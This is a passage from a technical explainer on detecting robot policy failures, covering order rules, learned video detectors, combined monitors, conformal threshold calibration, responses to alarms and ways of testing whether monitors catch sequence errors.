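| 4 | no | no | 1 | kept | undecided | kept |
| 5 | no | no | 1 | kept | undecided | kept |
| 6 | no | no | 1 | kept | undecided | kept |
| 7 | no | no | 1 | kept | undecided | undecided |
| 8 | no | no | 1 | kept | undecided | undecided |
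| 9 | no | no | 1 | kept | broken | undecided |
| 10 | no | yes | 1 | kept | broken | broken (false alarm) |

The grasp at step 3 permanently satisfies the order rule, because no later event can put the cup on the shelf before the grasp. The deadline rule is undecided until step 9, when it is violated, and the cup's arrival at step 10 doesn't change that. The grasp drops out of the short-window monitor's window at step 7, so that monitor raises a false alarm about the order at step 10.

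Waiting until step 9 wastes time if the run went wrong early. The engineer can set earlier deadlines for parts of the task:

grasped within four steps: F≤4 grasp

on the shelf within five steps of any grasp: G (grasp → F≤5 shelf)

G means "at every step", and the arrow means "if the first is true, the second must be too". An arm that never grasps the cup would now set off the alarm at step 4, 30 seconds earlier than under the single deadline. The slow run in the table would set it off at step 8. Each deadline should be set from the calibration runs, like the time limit for a progress timer.

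These rules all depend on correct information about the grasp and the shelf. Suppose a camera program wrongly reports that the cup is on the shelf in 1% of frames, and the arm grasps the cup at frame 80. If the monitor checks every frame and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false report in the first 79 frames is 1 − 0.99⁷⁹, or about 55%, so the monitor would wrongly flag more than half of all correct runs for breaking the order rule.

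Requiring the same report in three consecutive frames would remove nearly all of these false alarms. It would help less with a reflection that looks like a cup for several seconds. A single false report of a grasp sets the bit to 1 for the rest of the run, and the monitor will then miss a real violation. Where the robot has a direct signal, such as the barcode reader's output, the engineer should use that instead of the camera.

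### Learning to detect order mistakes from video

Sometimes the only data available is video, and nobody has written programs to recognise each step. *TIMID*, published in March 2026, trains a neural network to find violations directly from video and a short text describing the task and the mistake.

The researchers simulated three small wheeled robots in an arena with a toy lion and a green ball. They studied two rules, where *lion* is true when a robot is near the lion, and *ball* is true when a robot is near the ball:

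never at both at once: G ¬(lion ∧ ball)

ball before lion: ¬lion U ball

The sign ∧ means "and". U is a stronger "until" than W because it also requires a robot to reach the ball eventually. That requirement would need a deadline too.

Only the second rule describes a temporal anomaly. A single overhead image of one robot at the lion and another at the ball shows that the robots have broken the first rule. But a robot standing at the lion looks the same whether or not another robot visited the ball earlier.

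TIMID divides the video into short fragments and encodes each one with an existing video network. One part of the model then relates the fragments to one another and to their positions in time, and another relates them to the text. Each training video has a single label for whether it contains a mistake. Training lowers the highest frame score in normal videos and raises the average score of the highest-scoring frames, about one in 32, in faulty ones. The model learns to locate mistakes this way even though nobody has marked where they occur.

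The researchers generated more than 1,000 simulated videos from three camera angles and used 80% for training. They also filmed eight videos of real robots, half with mistakes, and tested the simulation-trained models on them without further training. A third dataset shows a real kitchen robot that sometimes grabs food directly instead of using a utensil. Detecting this requires little memory. The table gives frame-level F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

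| Method | Ball before lion | Never both at once | Kitchen robot | Eight real videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMID | 42.0 | 49.1 | 40.2 | 26.8 |
| Surveillance-video detector (PEL4VAD) | 18.9 | 45.5 | 13.3 | 15.5 |
| Vision-language model, fine-tuned | 14.1 | 30.7 | 51.2 | 13.2 |
| Vision-language model | 11.9 | 27.4 | 39.4 | 13.2 |
| Autoencoder | 7.1 | 16.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 |

After extra training on each dataset, the vision-language model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, performed best on the kitchen robot but scored about a third as high as TIMID on the order of visits. The surveillance detector almost matched TIMID on the rule that can be checked from a single image, but scored less than half as high on the ordering rule. TIMID is based on that detector and adds an explicit code for each fragment's position in the video, which may be why it handles order better. But TIMID also adds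 the text describing the rule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the position code.

A further experiment tested TIMID with parts removed. For the ordering rule, the part that handles time scored 38.9 alone, the part that handles text scored 27.4, and the full model scored 42.0, which is consistent with the rule depending on memory. For the other rule, the scores were 33.7 for time alone, 35.7 for text alone and 49.1 for both. The text part scored higher here, as expected for a rule that doesn't need memory, but a two-point difference is too small to mean much. Adding the time part to the text part also raised the score by 13.4 points. Neighbouring fragments may help when one robot hides another from a side camera, even though a clear overhead image would have been enough.

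TIMID's results are still too weak for a monitor that stops a robot. On the ordering rule, 49% of the frames it flagged contained a mistake, and it found 37% of all the frames with a mistake. On the real videos, it found only 19%. Those eight videos came from one camera and one arrangement of the objects, and only two contained an ordering mistake, so they are weak evidence of how the method would do elsewhere.

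The model also needs new training for every rule, including videos of robots breaking it. For the cup arm, storing a bit when the barcode reader beeps would be simpler and probably far more accurate. The researchers didn't test a hand-written monitor, such as one that tracks the robots with an object detector and stores whether any of them has visited the ball. Such a test would show when learning the whole rule from video is worth the extra training.

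### Vision-language models and the order of images

Qwen's poor score on the ordering rule could have had several causes, such as the unusual arena or a third robot unrelated to the task. In *What's the Catch?*, Hradil and Sánchez Villegas (2026) tested order on its own with TimeCatch. They took short sequences of images and swapped two neighbouring ones. Each image was unchanged, so a single-frame detector could not detect the swap. For comparison, they replaced one image in other sequences with random noise.

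The sequences came from two sets of simulated collisions, recordings of real driving, and competitive diving. Most contained four to eight images, usually a second or more apart. Images almost identical to their neighbours were removed, since nobody could notice a swap between them. Five openly available models then had to judge whether each sequence contained a swap. Half the sequences were unchanged, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

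| Task | Best result of any model on any dataset |
|---|---|
| Detect a noise image | 99.6% |
| Locate the noise image | 99.4% |
| Detect a swap | 57.4% |
| Locate the swap | 43.2% |

Most results for detecting a swap were closer to 50% than the best result was. Models located a swap better than chance when told that one was present, but Qwen3-VL-8B, which had the best overall results, tended to answer "position 2" wherever the swap was.

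People did much better on a sample of 72 sequences from each dataset. They detected 75% to 92% of swaps correctly, depending on the dataset, and located 83% to 89%. The paper describes this as near the ceiling, which overstates the 75% result. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) reports higher figures for people, who found 97% of temporal anomalies and 93% of anomalies visible within a frame. But those temporal anomalies included reversed motion and thoroughly shuffled frames, which are easier to notice than one swapped pair. Models, unlike people, did better on the anomalies visible within a frame.

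TimeCatch's comparison of swaps with noise isn't entirely fair, as Hradil and Sánchez Villegas acknowledge, because an image of pure static is far more conspicuous than a swap. The human results are better evidence that the models were missing something visible. The researchers also ruled out some simpler explanations. Swaps between very different images were only slightly easier for Qwen3-VL-8B than swaps between similar ones. Rewording the question made little difference, longer sequences didn't help, and letting the model reason before answering improved some results and worsened others.

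Within one family of models, the 32-billion-parameter version detected swaps more accurately than the 4-billion-parameter version, but its accuracy was still well below that on the noise task. The five models in the main test had about 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the researchers didn't test the much larger commercial models. An engineer who plans to use one of those should run the swap test on it first, which requires only some normal recordings and a few lines of code.

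These results are compatible with Sentinel's. To identify a stalled robot, a model has to detect that little has changed in twenty seconds, which is just as visible if two neighbouring images are swapped. Determining whether the arm scanned the cup before or after placing it is harder because the answer depends on the order of the images.

To check the order of steps, the engineer can ask the model about a single image, such as whether the gripper is holding the cup, and have ordinary code store the answer as the bit in the order rule. This is a simpler job for the model because it never has to compare two moments. If the model took 14 seconds to respond, as in Agia and colleagues' tests, the cup might already be on the shelf when the answer arrived, so the arm would have to wait for the answer before releasing the cup or use the gripper's own sensors instead.

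## Combining checks and setting the alarm threshold

The cup arm could run several of these monitors at once, such as a plan comparison to detect erratic movement and a progress timer to detect stalls. The engineer has to decide which monitors to include, how to combine them into one alarm and what the arm should do when the alarm sounds.

A single-frame check may still be worth including, even though it can't detect a fault that lies only in the order of the frames. It can react to the first odd frame, needs little computing power and can learn from normal data alone. In some experiments it also caught endless retrying, although detecting that would seem to require memory.

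### VLA-FAIL

Seligmann and colleagues combine a single-frame score with a plan-consistency score in their monitor VLA-FAIL, published in June 2026. The single-frame score uses the policy's internal features, the numbers its network computes just before it outputs a plan. There is one set of features for each action in the plan. After training the policy, the researchers run it once over all the training observations and record the mean μ_i and covariance Σ_i of the features for each action position i. During a run, the score for a new observation x is the largest squared Mahalanobis distance over all positions:

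s(x) = max over i of (f_i(x) − μ_i)ᵀ Σ_i⁻¹ (f_i(x) − μ_i)

These policies start every plan from random noise, which would also alter the features, so the monitor uses the same noise each time it computes f. The formula uses no earlier frames, and the researchers found that the score needs no smoothing.

The second score compares the planned gripper positions where two successive plans overlap, and divides by how far the new plan moves:

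c_t = mean of |old position − new position| / v

Here v is the range of the new plan's positions within the overlap, calculated separately for each direction. It has a fixed minimum so that a nearly motionless robot doesn't produce huge scores. The division makes a given disagreement count for more during slow, precise work. The monitor then smooths the result heavily:

S_t = 0.9 S_(t−1) + 0.1 c_t

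In the earlier jar example, the switched plan differs from the old one by an average of 14.7 centimetres and covers a range of 6 centimetres, so c is about 2.4. For the consistent plan, c is about 0.06. A single switch raises S by only about 0.24, and the effect then fades. If the policy switches every time it replans, S climbs towards 2.4 but takes seven plans to get halfway, which would be seven seconds on the cup arm. Seligmann and colleagues found that good detection required smoothing this strong.

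They tested both scores on six real-robot tasks with two policies, X-VLA and the larger π0.5. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve. For a random score, this area would roughly equal the share of runs that failed, so values can be compared only within the same task and policy.

| Task | X-VLA: single frame | X-VLA: plans | X-VLA: either | π0.5: single frame | π0.5: plans | π0.5: either |
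|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Drawer | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Cups | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Kitchen | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Stacking a T-shape | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Mixer | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The plan score was more accurate overall, averaging 0.89 against 0.82 for the single-frame score. Where the two were about equally accurate, the single-frame score usually gave the earlier alarm.

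Seligmann and colleagues recommend the combination because it does reasonably well on nearly every task. By this measure, though, it averages 0.86, slightly below the plan score alone. It helped on the drawer task, but adding a poor check to a good one can also make the monitor worse. With π0.5 in the kitchen, the single-frame score was weak, and including it lowered the result from 0.99 to 0.74.

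### How one frame can reveal a loop

The plan score did best when a failing robot made fast, jerky movements. Seligmann and colleagues observed that the single-frame score tended to catch more failures when the policy retried an action endlessly or fell back on a default movement that didn't fit the situation. They give no separate figures for retry loops, so it's hard to tell how large the advantage is there.

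This doesn't contradict the shuffling argument. A single-frame score can catch a loop only if some of its frames are unfamiliar to the policy, though those frames may look ordinary to a person. The policy learned from people's successful demonstrations of the task, which probably contain few frames of a gripper closed on nothing beside a cup it has just pushed aside.

The Mahalanobis distance finds such odd combinations well. Suppose one feature of the cup arm's policy increases as the hand gets lower, and another increases as the fingers open. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9 because in normal runs the hand is low only when the fingers are open or around the cup. If both features are 1.5, the squared distance is about 2.4. After an empty grasp, the hand is still low but the fingers are shut, so the features are 1.5 and −1.5. Neither value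 is unusual on its own, but the squared distance is 45.

*SAFE* (2025), a study of detectors that use a policy's internal features, found that failures can occupy their own region of feature space. With one policy in simulation, features from failed runs of different tasks gathered in the same region, and in one of these runs they entered it when the robot dropped a pot. With another policy, OpenVLA, the robot often froze or shook around one position, and the features formed small, tight clusters.

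On a real arm with 13 more varied tasks, there was no such clear separation, and no detector had an AUROC above 0.64 on unseen tasks. An unfamiliar region is therefore a useful clue when it exists, but an engineer can't count on it. An arm that hovers over the cup exactly as it does before a normal grasp would still get a low score.

### Other evidence for simple checks

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared nine scores, using only successful runs for training and calibration. The best overall was a density score, which estimates how probable the current observations are. A network learns to turn normal observations into vectors of random noise with a known spread. It tends to turn unfamiliar observations into longer vectors, so the squared length serves as the anomaly score.

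This method takes only the two latest observations as input, so it is nearly a single-frame check. In simulation, it was among the three most accurate methods in 11 of 16 comparisons, while STAC, which compares batches of plans, was in the top three in 9. This method took about 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 for STAC.

These tests weren't designed to require memory. The failures that Xu and colleagues illustrate include a part slipping from the gripper, a dropped hammer and a badly folded towel, each of which a camera can capture in one image. They list as a limitation that their scores don't use longer histories.

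Memory doesn't always help a detector that uses internal features, either. *SAFE* trained two small networks, called probes, to predict failure from a policy's features. One scores each step separately and adds up the scores. The other is recurrent and learns which information to keep from earlier steps. Huang and colleagues later compared both probes using the first quarter of each run. The table gives the AUROC.

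| Policy and tasks | Step-wise, seen tasks | Recurrent, seen tasks | Step-wise, unseen tasks | Recurrent, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, tabletop | 0.773 | 0.782 | 0.589 | 0.592 |
| OpenVLA, tabletop | 0.809 | 0.757 | 0.679 | 0.559 |
| GR00T, household | 0.742 | 0.709 | 0.615 | 0.613 |
| π0.5, short household | 0.737 | 0.749 | 0.710 | 0.731 |
| π0.5, longer household | 0.747 | 0.809 | not tested | not tested |

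The recurrent probe did better in five of the nine comparisons, but its average was slightly lower, at 0.700 against 0.711. Its clearest gain was on the longer tasks, where memory should matter most.

The step-wise probe has some memory, because its running total includes every earlier step. This comparison is therefore between simple addition and a learned memory. The running total may also partly reflect elapsed time, since a quarter of a failed run usually contains more steps than a quarter of a successful one.

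For the cup arm, the single-frame check works best for unfamiliar situations, including a blocked camera, a fallen cup and some failed grasps. The plan comparison is for a policy that keeps changing its plan. Neither check replaces a progress timer or an order rule. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that confidently stops or doesn't follow its instructions.

### Either check or both

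The simplest ways to combine two checks are to sound the alarm when either one exceeds its threshold, or only when both do. Suppose each check raises a false alarm in 5% of successful runs and catches 70% of failures.

| Rule | False alarms if the checks are independent | Highest possible false alarm rate | Failures caught if the checks are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 9.75% | 10% | 91% |
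| Both | 0.25% | 5% | 49% |

Under the "either" rule, the false alarm rate is 10% if the two checks never raise false alarms in the same run. Under the "both" rule, the rate reaches 5% only if they always raise false alarms together. Real checks fall between these extremes, since a slightly clumsy but successful run may trigger both.

VLA-FAIL uses the "either" rule. When π0.5 stacked the T-shape, the plan score caught 35% of failures, the single-frame score 53% and the combination 66%, with no false alarms. On the drawer task with the same policy, the combination caught 69% of failures, compared with 50% and 61% for the separate scores. But its false alarm rate was 33%, compared with 25% for the plan score and 12% for the single-frame score.

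Römer and colleagues chose the "both" rule for their monitor, FIPER. Its first check measures how unfamiliar the observations are. One network is trained on observations from successful runs to match the output of a second network, whose weights are random and fixed. The match is usually poor on unfamiliar observations, and the size of the error is the score. The second check, ACE, measures how widely the policy's possible plans spread. FIPER adds up each score over a short window and raises an alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds at the same time.

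The reasoning for combining the checks is that a policy can often cope with an unfamiliar object, and its plans can be briefly uncertain in a successful run, but both together suggest that the run may fail. Averaged over five tasks, balanced accuracy was 67% with the first check alone, 74% with the second alone and 78% with both. The combined alarm came later than the alarm from either check alone.

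Römer and colleagues also tested the "either" rule. With a constant threshold, it caught 93% of failures but raised false alarms in 57% of successful runs. The "both" rule caught 59% and raised false alarms in 13%. They suggest the "either" rule where a failure could endanger people or damage expensive equipment.

The choice also depends on whether the two checks detect the same faults. Requiring agreement is reasonable if both should react to the fault, but checks for different faults need the "either" rule. For example, if the cup arm's monitor required a plan comparison and a progress timer to agree, it would miss every stall in which the plans are consistent.

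To keep the combined false alarm rate at 5%, the engineer can allow each of the two checks 2.5%. This works however the checks are related, but it may be stricter than necessary. A less strict method is to divide each score by its usual highest value in normal runs, take the larger of the two results at each moment and set one threshold for that combined score. This threshold accounts for any tendency of the checks to raise false alarms together.

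### From a frame's score to a run's threshold

Suppose 1% of normal frames exceed the threshold and the frames are independent. The probability that a 600-frame run produces no false alarm is:

0.99⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0024

About 99.8% of successful runs would therefore be interrupted. To limit false alarms to 5% of runs, only about one normal frame in 11,700 could exceed the threshold. These figures are rough because neighbouring frames aren't independent, but they show why the engineer should calibrate the threshold on whole runs.

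A run produces a false alarm if its highest score passes the threshold. The engineer therefore takes the highest score from each calibration run, sorts these values from smallest to largest and uses one of them as the threshold. This is a form of conformal calibration, a method that turns a set of past scores into a limit with a known error rate. For n runs and a target false alarm rate α, the position in the sorted list is:

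k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 50 runs and a target of 5%, k is 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, rounded up to 49. The threshold is the 49th smallest value, which is the second highest.

If the next successful run is like the 50 calibration runs, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%. This holds whatever the shape of the score distribution and however the frames within a run are related.

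With 10 runs, k is 10.45, which rounds up to 11, but there are only 10 values. Even with the highest value as the threshold, a new run would exceed it with probability 1/11, or 9.1%, so no finite threshold can guarantee 5%. The engineer needs at least 19 runs, because the probability of exceeding the highest value is then exactly 1/20.

| Calibration runs | Threshold for a 5% target | Expected false alarm rate | Chance that the true rate is above 10% |
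|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | – | – |
| 19 | Highest value | 5.0% | 14% |
| 20 | Highest value | 4.8% | 12% |
| 50 | 49th smallest | 3.9% | 3% |
| 100 | 96th smallest | 5.0% | 2% |

The last column matters because the guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. A particular set may contain unusually smooth runs and give a threshold that is too low. With 19 runs, there is about a one-in-seven chance that the monitor will interrupt more than a tenth of successful runs. Calibrating on more runs reduces that chance.

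Small calibration sets can also make a monitor miss failures. With 20 runs, the highest value sets the threshold, so one odd run can raise it a lot. Seligmann and colleagues calibrated on 20 runs and attribute some of their poor detection rates to such outliers. On the blocks task with π0.5, the single-frame check caught only 3% of failures, although its area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was 0.73.

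Römer and colleagues used 50 successful runs for each simulated task but only 10 for each real one, and averaged their results over targets from 1% to 10%. By the ranking argument, 10 runs can guarantee only the 10% target. Splitting a 5% target evenly between two checks also requires more data, because each check then has a 2.5% target, which needs at least 39 runs.

None of this guarantees that the monitor will detect failures. A monitor that never sounded an alarm would have a false alarm rate of zero, so the engineer still has to test it on failures.

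### When new runs differ from calibration runs

The ranking argument assumes that a new successful run is as likely to score high as any calibration run, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability. On the cup arm, a moved camera, a different kitchen, a retrained policy or a worn gripper could make this assumption false.

Xu and colleagues changed the starting conditions of their real towel-folding and cleaning tasks, for example by crumpling the towel and adding a blue spatula. With thresholds set from ordinary runs, some methods flagged nearly every successful run in the new conditions. Thresholds set from successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but someone has to collect those runs each time the conditions change. Xu and colleagues note that many of the flagged successes were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable.

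A change of task can have the same effect. *SAFE* calibrated on familiar tasks and tested on unseen ones. False alarm rates stayed close to the target in two of the five test environments and exceeded it in the other three.

The engineer can also break the assumption without changing the robot, by training the detector on the calibration runs. The detector may then give those runs lower scores than it gives new ones, which makes the threshold too low. Römer and colleagues used the same runs for both purposes and report that this worked well in practice, but they acknowledge that their guarantee strictly requires separate sets. The same problem arises if the engineer tries several window lengths and keeps the one that gives the lowest scores on the calibration runs.

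Longer tasks also need new calibration, because a 60-second run has twice as many frames as a 30-second run and so has more chances to produce a high score.

### Constant and time-varying thresholds

A constant threshold has to be above the highest score in a normal run. Suppose the cup arm's score normally reaches 8 during the grasp, when contact makes the movement hard to predict, but stays below 2 while the arm carries the cup. A constant threshold of 9 would miss a fault that raises the score to 6 on the way to the shelf, but a threshold that fell to 3 after the grasp would catch it.

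Xu and colleagues, *SAFE* and Römer and colleagues all test time-varying thresholds of this kind. The engineer divides the calibration runs into two groups. The first group provides the average score μ_t and a measure of spread σ_t at each moment. For each run in the second group, the engineer finds the largest value of:

(s_t − μ_t) / σ_t

These values replace the highest scores in the conformal calculation. If h is the resulting limit, the threshold at time t is μ_t + hσ_t. Each run still contributes a single largest value, so the false alarm guarantee still applies to whole runs. However, only runs in the second group count towards the minimum of 19.

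A simpler version takes the 95th percentile of the scores at each moment separately. It has the same flaw as a threshold based on single frames, because a run has many chances to exceed it. Römer and colleagues compared all three types under their "both" rule.

| Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time of alarm, as a share of the maximum run length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
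| Time-varying, calibrated on whole runs | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Time-varying, separate percentile at each step | 92% | 35% | 0.30 |

Calibrating on whole runs caught more failures than the constant threshold, with only slightly more false alarms. Separate percentiles caught the most failures and gave the earliest alarms, but interrupted more than a third of successful runs. The successful runs included some with altered objects and layouts, which is one reason all three false-alarm rates exceed the targets of 1% to 10%.

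A time-varying threshold can trigger alarms much sooner when the score accumulates, as STAC's does. When Xu and colleagues replaced STAC's constant threshold with a time-varying one, the average alarm time fell from 352 steps to 119 on a task where a simulated arm puts a square nut on a peg. Successful runs of that task took 151 steps on average. Alarms came sooner in all eight test settings, but a weighted measure of accuracy improved in only five. In one setting where the researchers shifted the camera during a two-armed task, that measure fell from 0.72 to 0.46.

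Time-varying thresholds work badly when successful runs have very different lengths. Suppose some cup runs finish at second 30 and others at second 55. At second 25, one arm may be placing the cup while another is still reaching for it, so the average score mixes two stages of the task and isn't typical of either. A slow arm that grasps the cup at second 25 could reach its normal score of 8 when the threshold has already fallen to 3, causing a false alarm.

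The calibration data also run out, since after second 30 the average comes only from the slower runs, and after second 55 there are no scores. The engineer could extend each finished run by repeating its last score, but those scores would be made up, because the robot had already finished the task. Seligmann and colleagues use constant thresholds for this reason and give the drawer task as an example.

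For the cup arm, the engineer could set the threshold by the stage of the task instead of by elapsed time. One threshold would apply until the gripper holds the cup, and another afterwards. This would allow for difficult moments even when runs go at different speeds. The two thresholds would have to share the 5% allowance for false alarms, because a successful run could trigger one under either threshold.

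### Choosing the response

The acceptable false alarm rate depends on what happens after the alarm. Suppose the cup arm makes 200 successful runs a day. At a 5% false alarm rate, a monitor that calls a person at every alarm would make about 10 needless calls a day, wasting 50 minutes if each takes five minutes. If the arm instead pauses for three seconds to check again, even a 20% rate would waste two minutes a day.

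An engineer can therefore set a low threshold for responses that cause little disruption and a higher one for responses that cause more. The right threshold also depends on the type of fault.

| Alarm | First response | If the problem continues |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper approaches the shelf too fast | Stop at once | Call a person |
| The plans keep switching sides of the jar | Stop, back away and plan again | Call a person |
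| Three grasps have failed | Open the gripper and try from another angle | Call a person after two more attempts |
| The cup skipped the barcode reader | Take the cup back to the reader | Call a person |
| The camera image is unfamiliar, but the arm is making progress | Slow down | Stop and call a person |

Stopping is usually the right response to a hazard. But a mobile robot that stops in a doorway may block someone's way out, so it should have a safe place to move to before it stops.

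Retrying makes sense when the failure is harmless and the monitor can identify it. *ProbeAct* (2026) describes an automatic correction for empty grasps. A probe estimates the object's position from the policy's internal features, and a simple program checks whether the object moves with the gripper. If it doesn't, the system makes the smallest change to the policy's next action that steers the gripper away from the failed position, so the robot can try again. An anomaly score alone isn't enough for this, because the correction depends on what went wrong and where the object is.

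A general alarm gives no such information. If the monitor detects only that the policy's features are unfamiliar, letting the same policy continue may repeat the failure, so calling a person is the better choice.

Automatic retries can create a loop in which the monitor interrupts the arm, and the arm starts again and fails in the same way. The engineer should reset the smoothed scores after a recovery, since a high value left over from the failed attempt could set off the alarm again immediately. The recovery count should carry over, so that the arm eventually stops and alerts an operator.

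## Testing whether the monitor detects what it should

A calibrated monitor still needs testing on failures, but ordinary failures aren't enough to tell whether it catches temporal anomalies. If most failed cup runs end with the cup on the floor, a single-frame detector will catch most of them. A temporal monitor could match that detection rate without using its memory of earlier frames. The engineer also needs test runs in which every frame is normal and only the sequence is wrong.

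### Building the test runs

The cheapest way to make such runs is to edit recordings of successful ones.

| Edit | Example for the cup arm | Effect on single frames |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder steps | Put the barcode scan after the approach to the shelf | None |
| Repeat a segment | Play the six-second grasp four times | Some frames occur more often |
| Slow the motion | Show each image of the carry five times | Some frames occur more often |
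| Add a small lasting offset | Shift the wrist reading from second 20 onwards | Slightly different readings |

With camera images, the first three edits add no new frames. If the test set contains each original and its edited copy, both have the same highest single-frame score, so a single-frame detector that scores each run by its highest frame score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Any other value points to a mistake, such as an edit that recompressed the video and slightly altered the images.

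An offset is always detectable to some degree from single readings. With independent noise, an offset of a quarter of a standard deviation gives an AUROC of 0.57 for single readings and 0.92 for averages of 64. Doubling the offset raises the single-reading AUROC to 0.64, so the engineer should keep the offset small and report both the single-reading and averaged results.

Reordering also creates splices. If the cup jumps from the gripper to the table in a tenth of a second, a monitor that compares neighbouring frames will flag the jump, whether or not it can detect the wrong order. The engineer can reduce this problem by cutting where the arm is in nearly the same pose on both sides. The engineer can also join two successful runs at the same stage to make a control recording that has a splice but the correct order. If the monitor flags the control as often as the reordered runs, it is detecting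 splices.

Edited recordings work well for testing faults in the data the monitor receives. For faults in the robot's actions or movement, Mittag and colleagues use live simulation instead, because the policy reacts to the fault and later states change. But live faults can soon produce frames that look odd on their own. In one LunarLander test, the craft's engines increasingly repeated an old command instead of following new ones. The best of eight detectors was a density estimate that takes one state at a time (AUROC 0.919), because the fault had pushed the craft into unusual states. The engineer should therefore run a single-frame detector on live faults too, and report separately the runs it catches.

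Even simpler baselines are worth including, such as the absolute value of the raw signal, which Boggia and colleagues use as an anomaly score. If that works well, the test doesn't need a more complex model. For robots, elapsed time is another good baseline, since failed runs tend to last longer.

The engineer should also fix the strength of each fault before running the monitor, because strengthening a fault until the monitor catches it guarantees a good result. Mittag and colleagues, in their later study of fifteen detectors, chose fault strengths based only on their measured effect on the simulation. They excluded 15 of 54 combinations of task and fault, some because a higher setting sometimes had a smaller effect.

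### The one-frame and shuffled-frame controls

The engineer runs the monitor twice, once with its full window and once with the window cut to a single frame. The difference in AUROC shows how much temporal context contributes. The one-frame version's AUROC should fall to 0.5 on the reordered runs, but it may fall much less on ordinary failures. If it falls only from 0.90 to 0.88, a simpler monitor would detect those failures nearly as well.

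The one-frame version must have no other access to the past, which means removing running totals, recurrent memory, the previous action plan and the elapsed time. The earlier test of ACTI with a one-step window didn't meet this condition because each score still compared one state with the next, so it measured the value of averaging rather than of all temporal information.

The engineer should also retrain the one-frame version and set its threshold again. Filling a 64-frame window with copies of the current frame is quicker but misleading, because a window of identical frames looks like a stall.

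For the second control, the engineer takes windows from successful runs, shuffles the frames inside each one and scores the windows again. Each frame's commands should move with it, since otherwise the monitor could detect the shuffle from mismatched frames and commands. A monitor that scores the shuffled windows as normal isn't using the order of the frames. Like a moving average, it may catch a lasting offset but not a skipped step or a retry loop whose frames are all normal.

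If a monitor flags the shuffled windows, that is only weak evidence that it tracks the order of events, because it may be reacting to the cup jumping about several times a second. A harder test cuts the whole 60-second run into six ten-second blocks and shuffles those. Movement within each block stays normal, and the cup can jump only at the five joins between blocks. A monitor that flags shuffled frames but not shuffled blocks uses order only over short stretches. It might catch jitter, but it would probably miss a cup that reached the shelf before the barcode reader.

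Mittag and colleagues used two further checks to catch errors in the test software. A fault of zero strength should reproduce the clean run exactly, and shuffling the commands should not change the scores of a detector that doesn't use them. Both checks passed in their study.

### When scores rise in normal runs

Many anomaly scores drift upwards during a normal run, for example because the later stages of a task involve more contact and are harder to predict. A test that compares scores after a fault with scores before it will count this drift as detection.

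Suppose the scores in a successful cup run are 1, 2, 3 and 4 at seconds 10, 20, 40 and 50. If the engineer pretends that a fault began at second 30, the AUROC is 1.0 even though nothing went wrong, because both later scores are higher than both earlier ones.

Mittag and colleagues' matched-time method removes this error by comparing each score with the score at the same moment in a clean run simulated with the same random seed. For the cup run, the pretend fault changes nothing, so the later scores are 3 and 4 in both runs and the AUROC is 0.5. If a real fault raised the faulty run's scores to 5 and 6, the AUROC would be 1.0.

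The drift is large in practice. Under the before-and-after comparison, eight of the fifteen detectors falsely detected a fault in clean runs. In the earlier benchmark, a detector that measured how quickly similar trajectories move apart had an average AUROC over nine faults of 0.90 under the before-and-after comparison, but only 0.54 with matched times. It scored 0.81 on clean runs with a pretend fault. Scores can also drift downwards, which hides real detections. The density estimate scored 0.38 on the same clean runs.

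Drift can also distort conclusions about why a monitor works. In Mittag and colleagues' pilot with one policy, adding the robot's commands to the detector appeared to raise AUROC by 0.09. The gain was only 0.01 when they matched times and used ten policies per task.

Making an exact twin is difficult even in simulation. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) tests how robot policies cope when something changes mid-task. Restoring a saved simulator state introduced errors of up to 1 centimetre, so the benchmark replays every action from the initial reset. Of 293 replays with no change applied, 283 matched the original exactly and 290 had the same outcome on every instruction.

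CALVIN-MAX includes a third run, in which the change is already in place when the affected instruction begins. Pakdamansavoji uses it to study policies, but it would suit monitors as well. If a monitor gives equally high scores when a block moves during the reach and when the block is in its new place from the start, it is probably reacting to an unfamiliar scene rather than to the movement.

A physical robot has no exact twin, so the engineer can instead compare each moment with the same stage of several successful runs, matching by stage because runs differ in pace. The pretend-fault test doesn't need a twin. If it gives an AUROC far from 0.5 on successful runs, the before-and-after comparison is unreliable for that monitor.

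### Measuring how late the alarm comes

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still raise the alarm too late. In the LunarLander benchmark, PEDM had the best average AUROC, 0.874, but took an average of 272 steps out of a possible 334 to raise an alarm. A detector based on averages, slopes and similar features of a window had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.839, but took only 49 steps.

Much of that gap came from the thresholds. PEDM's threshold was the highest score in a set of clean data, while most of the other detectors used a high percentile, which allows more false alarms. In the later study, which used the same percentile rule for nearly every detector, PEDM's delay was 12.5 steps, although the tasks and faults also differed. Delays are therefore comparable only at the same false alarm rate. Detection delay also doesn't count alarms before the fault, so a monitor that sounds constantly has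 a delay of zero.

Averaging the delay over only the detected failures also favours monitors that miss the hard cases. Seligmann and colleagues avoid this with the penalised detection time. Like Römer and colleagues, they divide the time of the first alarm by the run's maximum length, but they count a failed run with no alarm as 1. The table shows the penalised detection time for three failed cup runs of 60 seconds.

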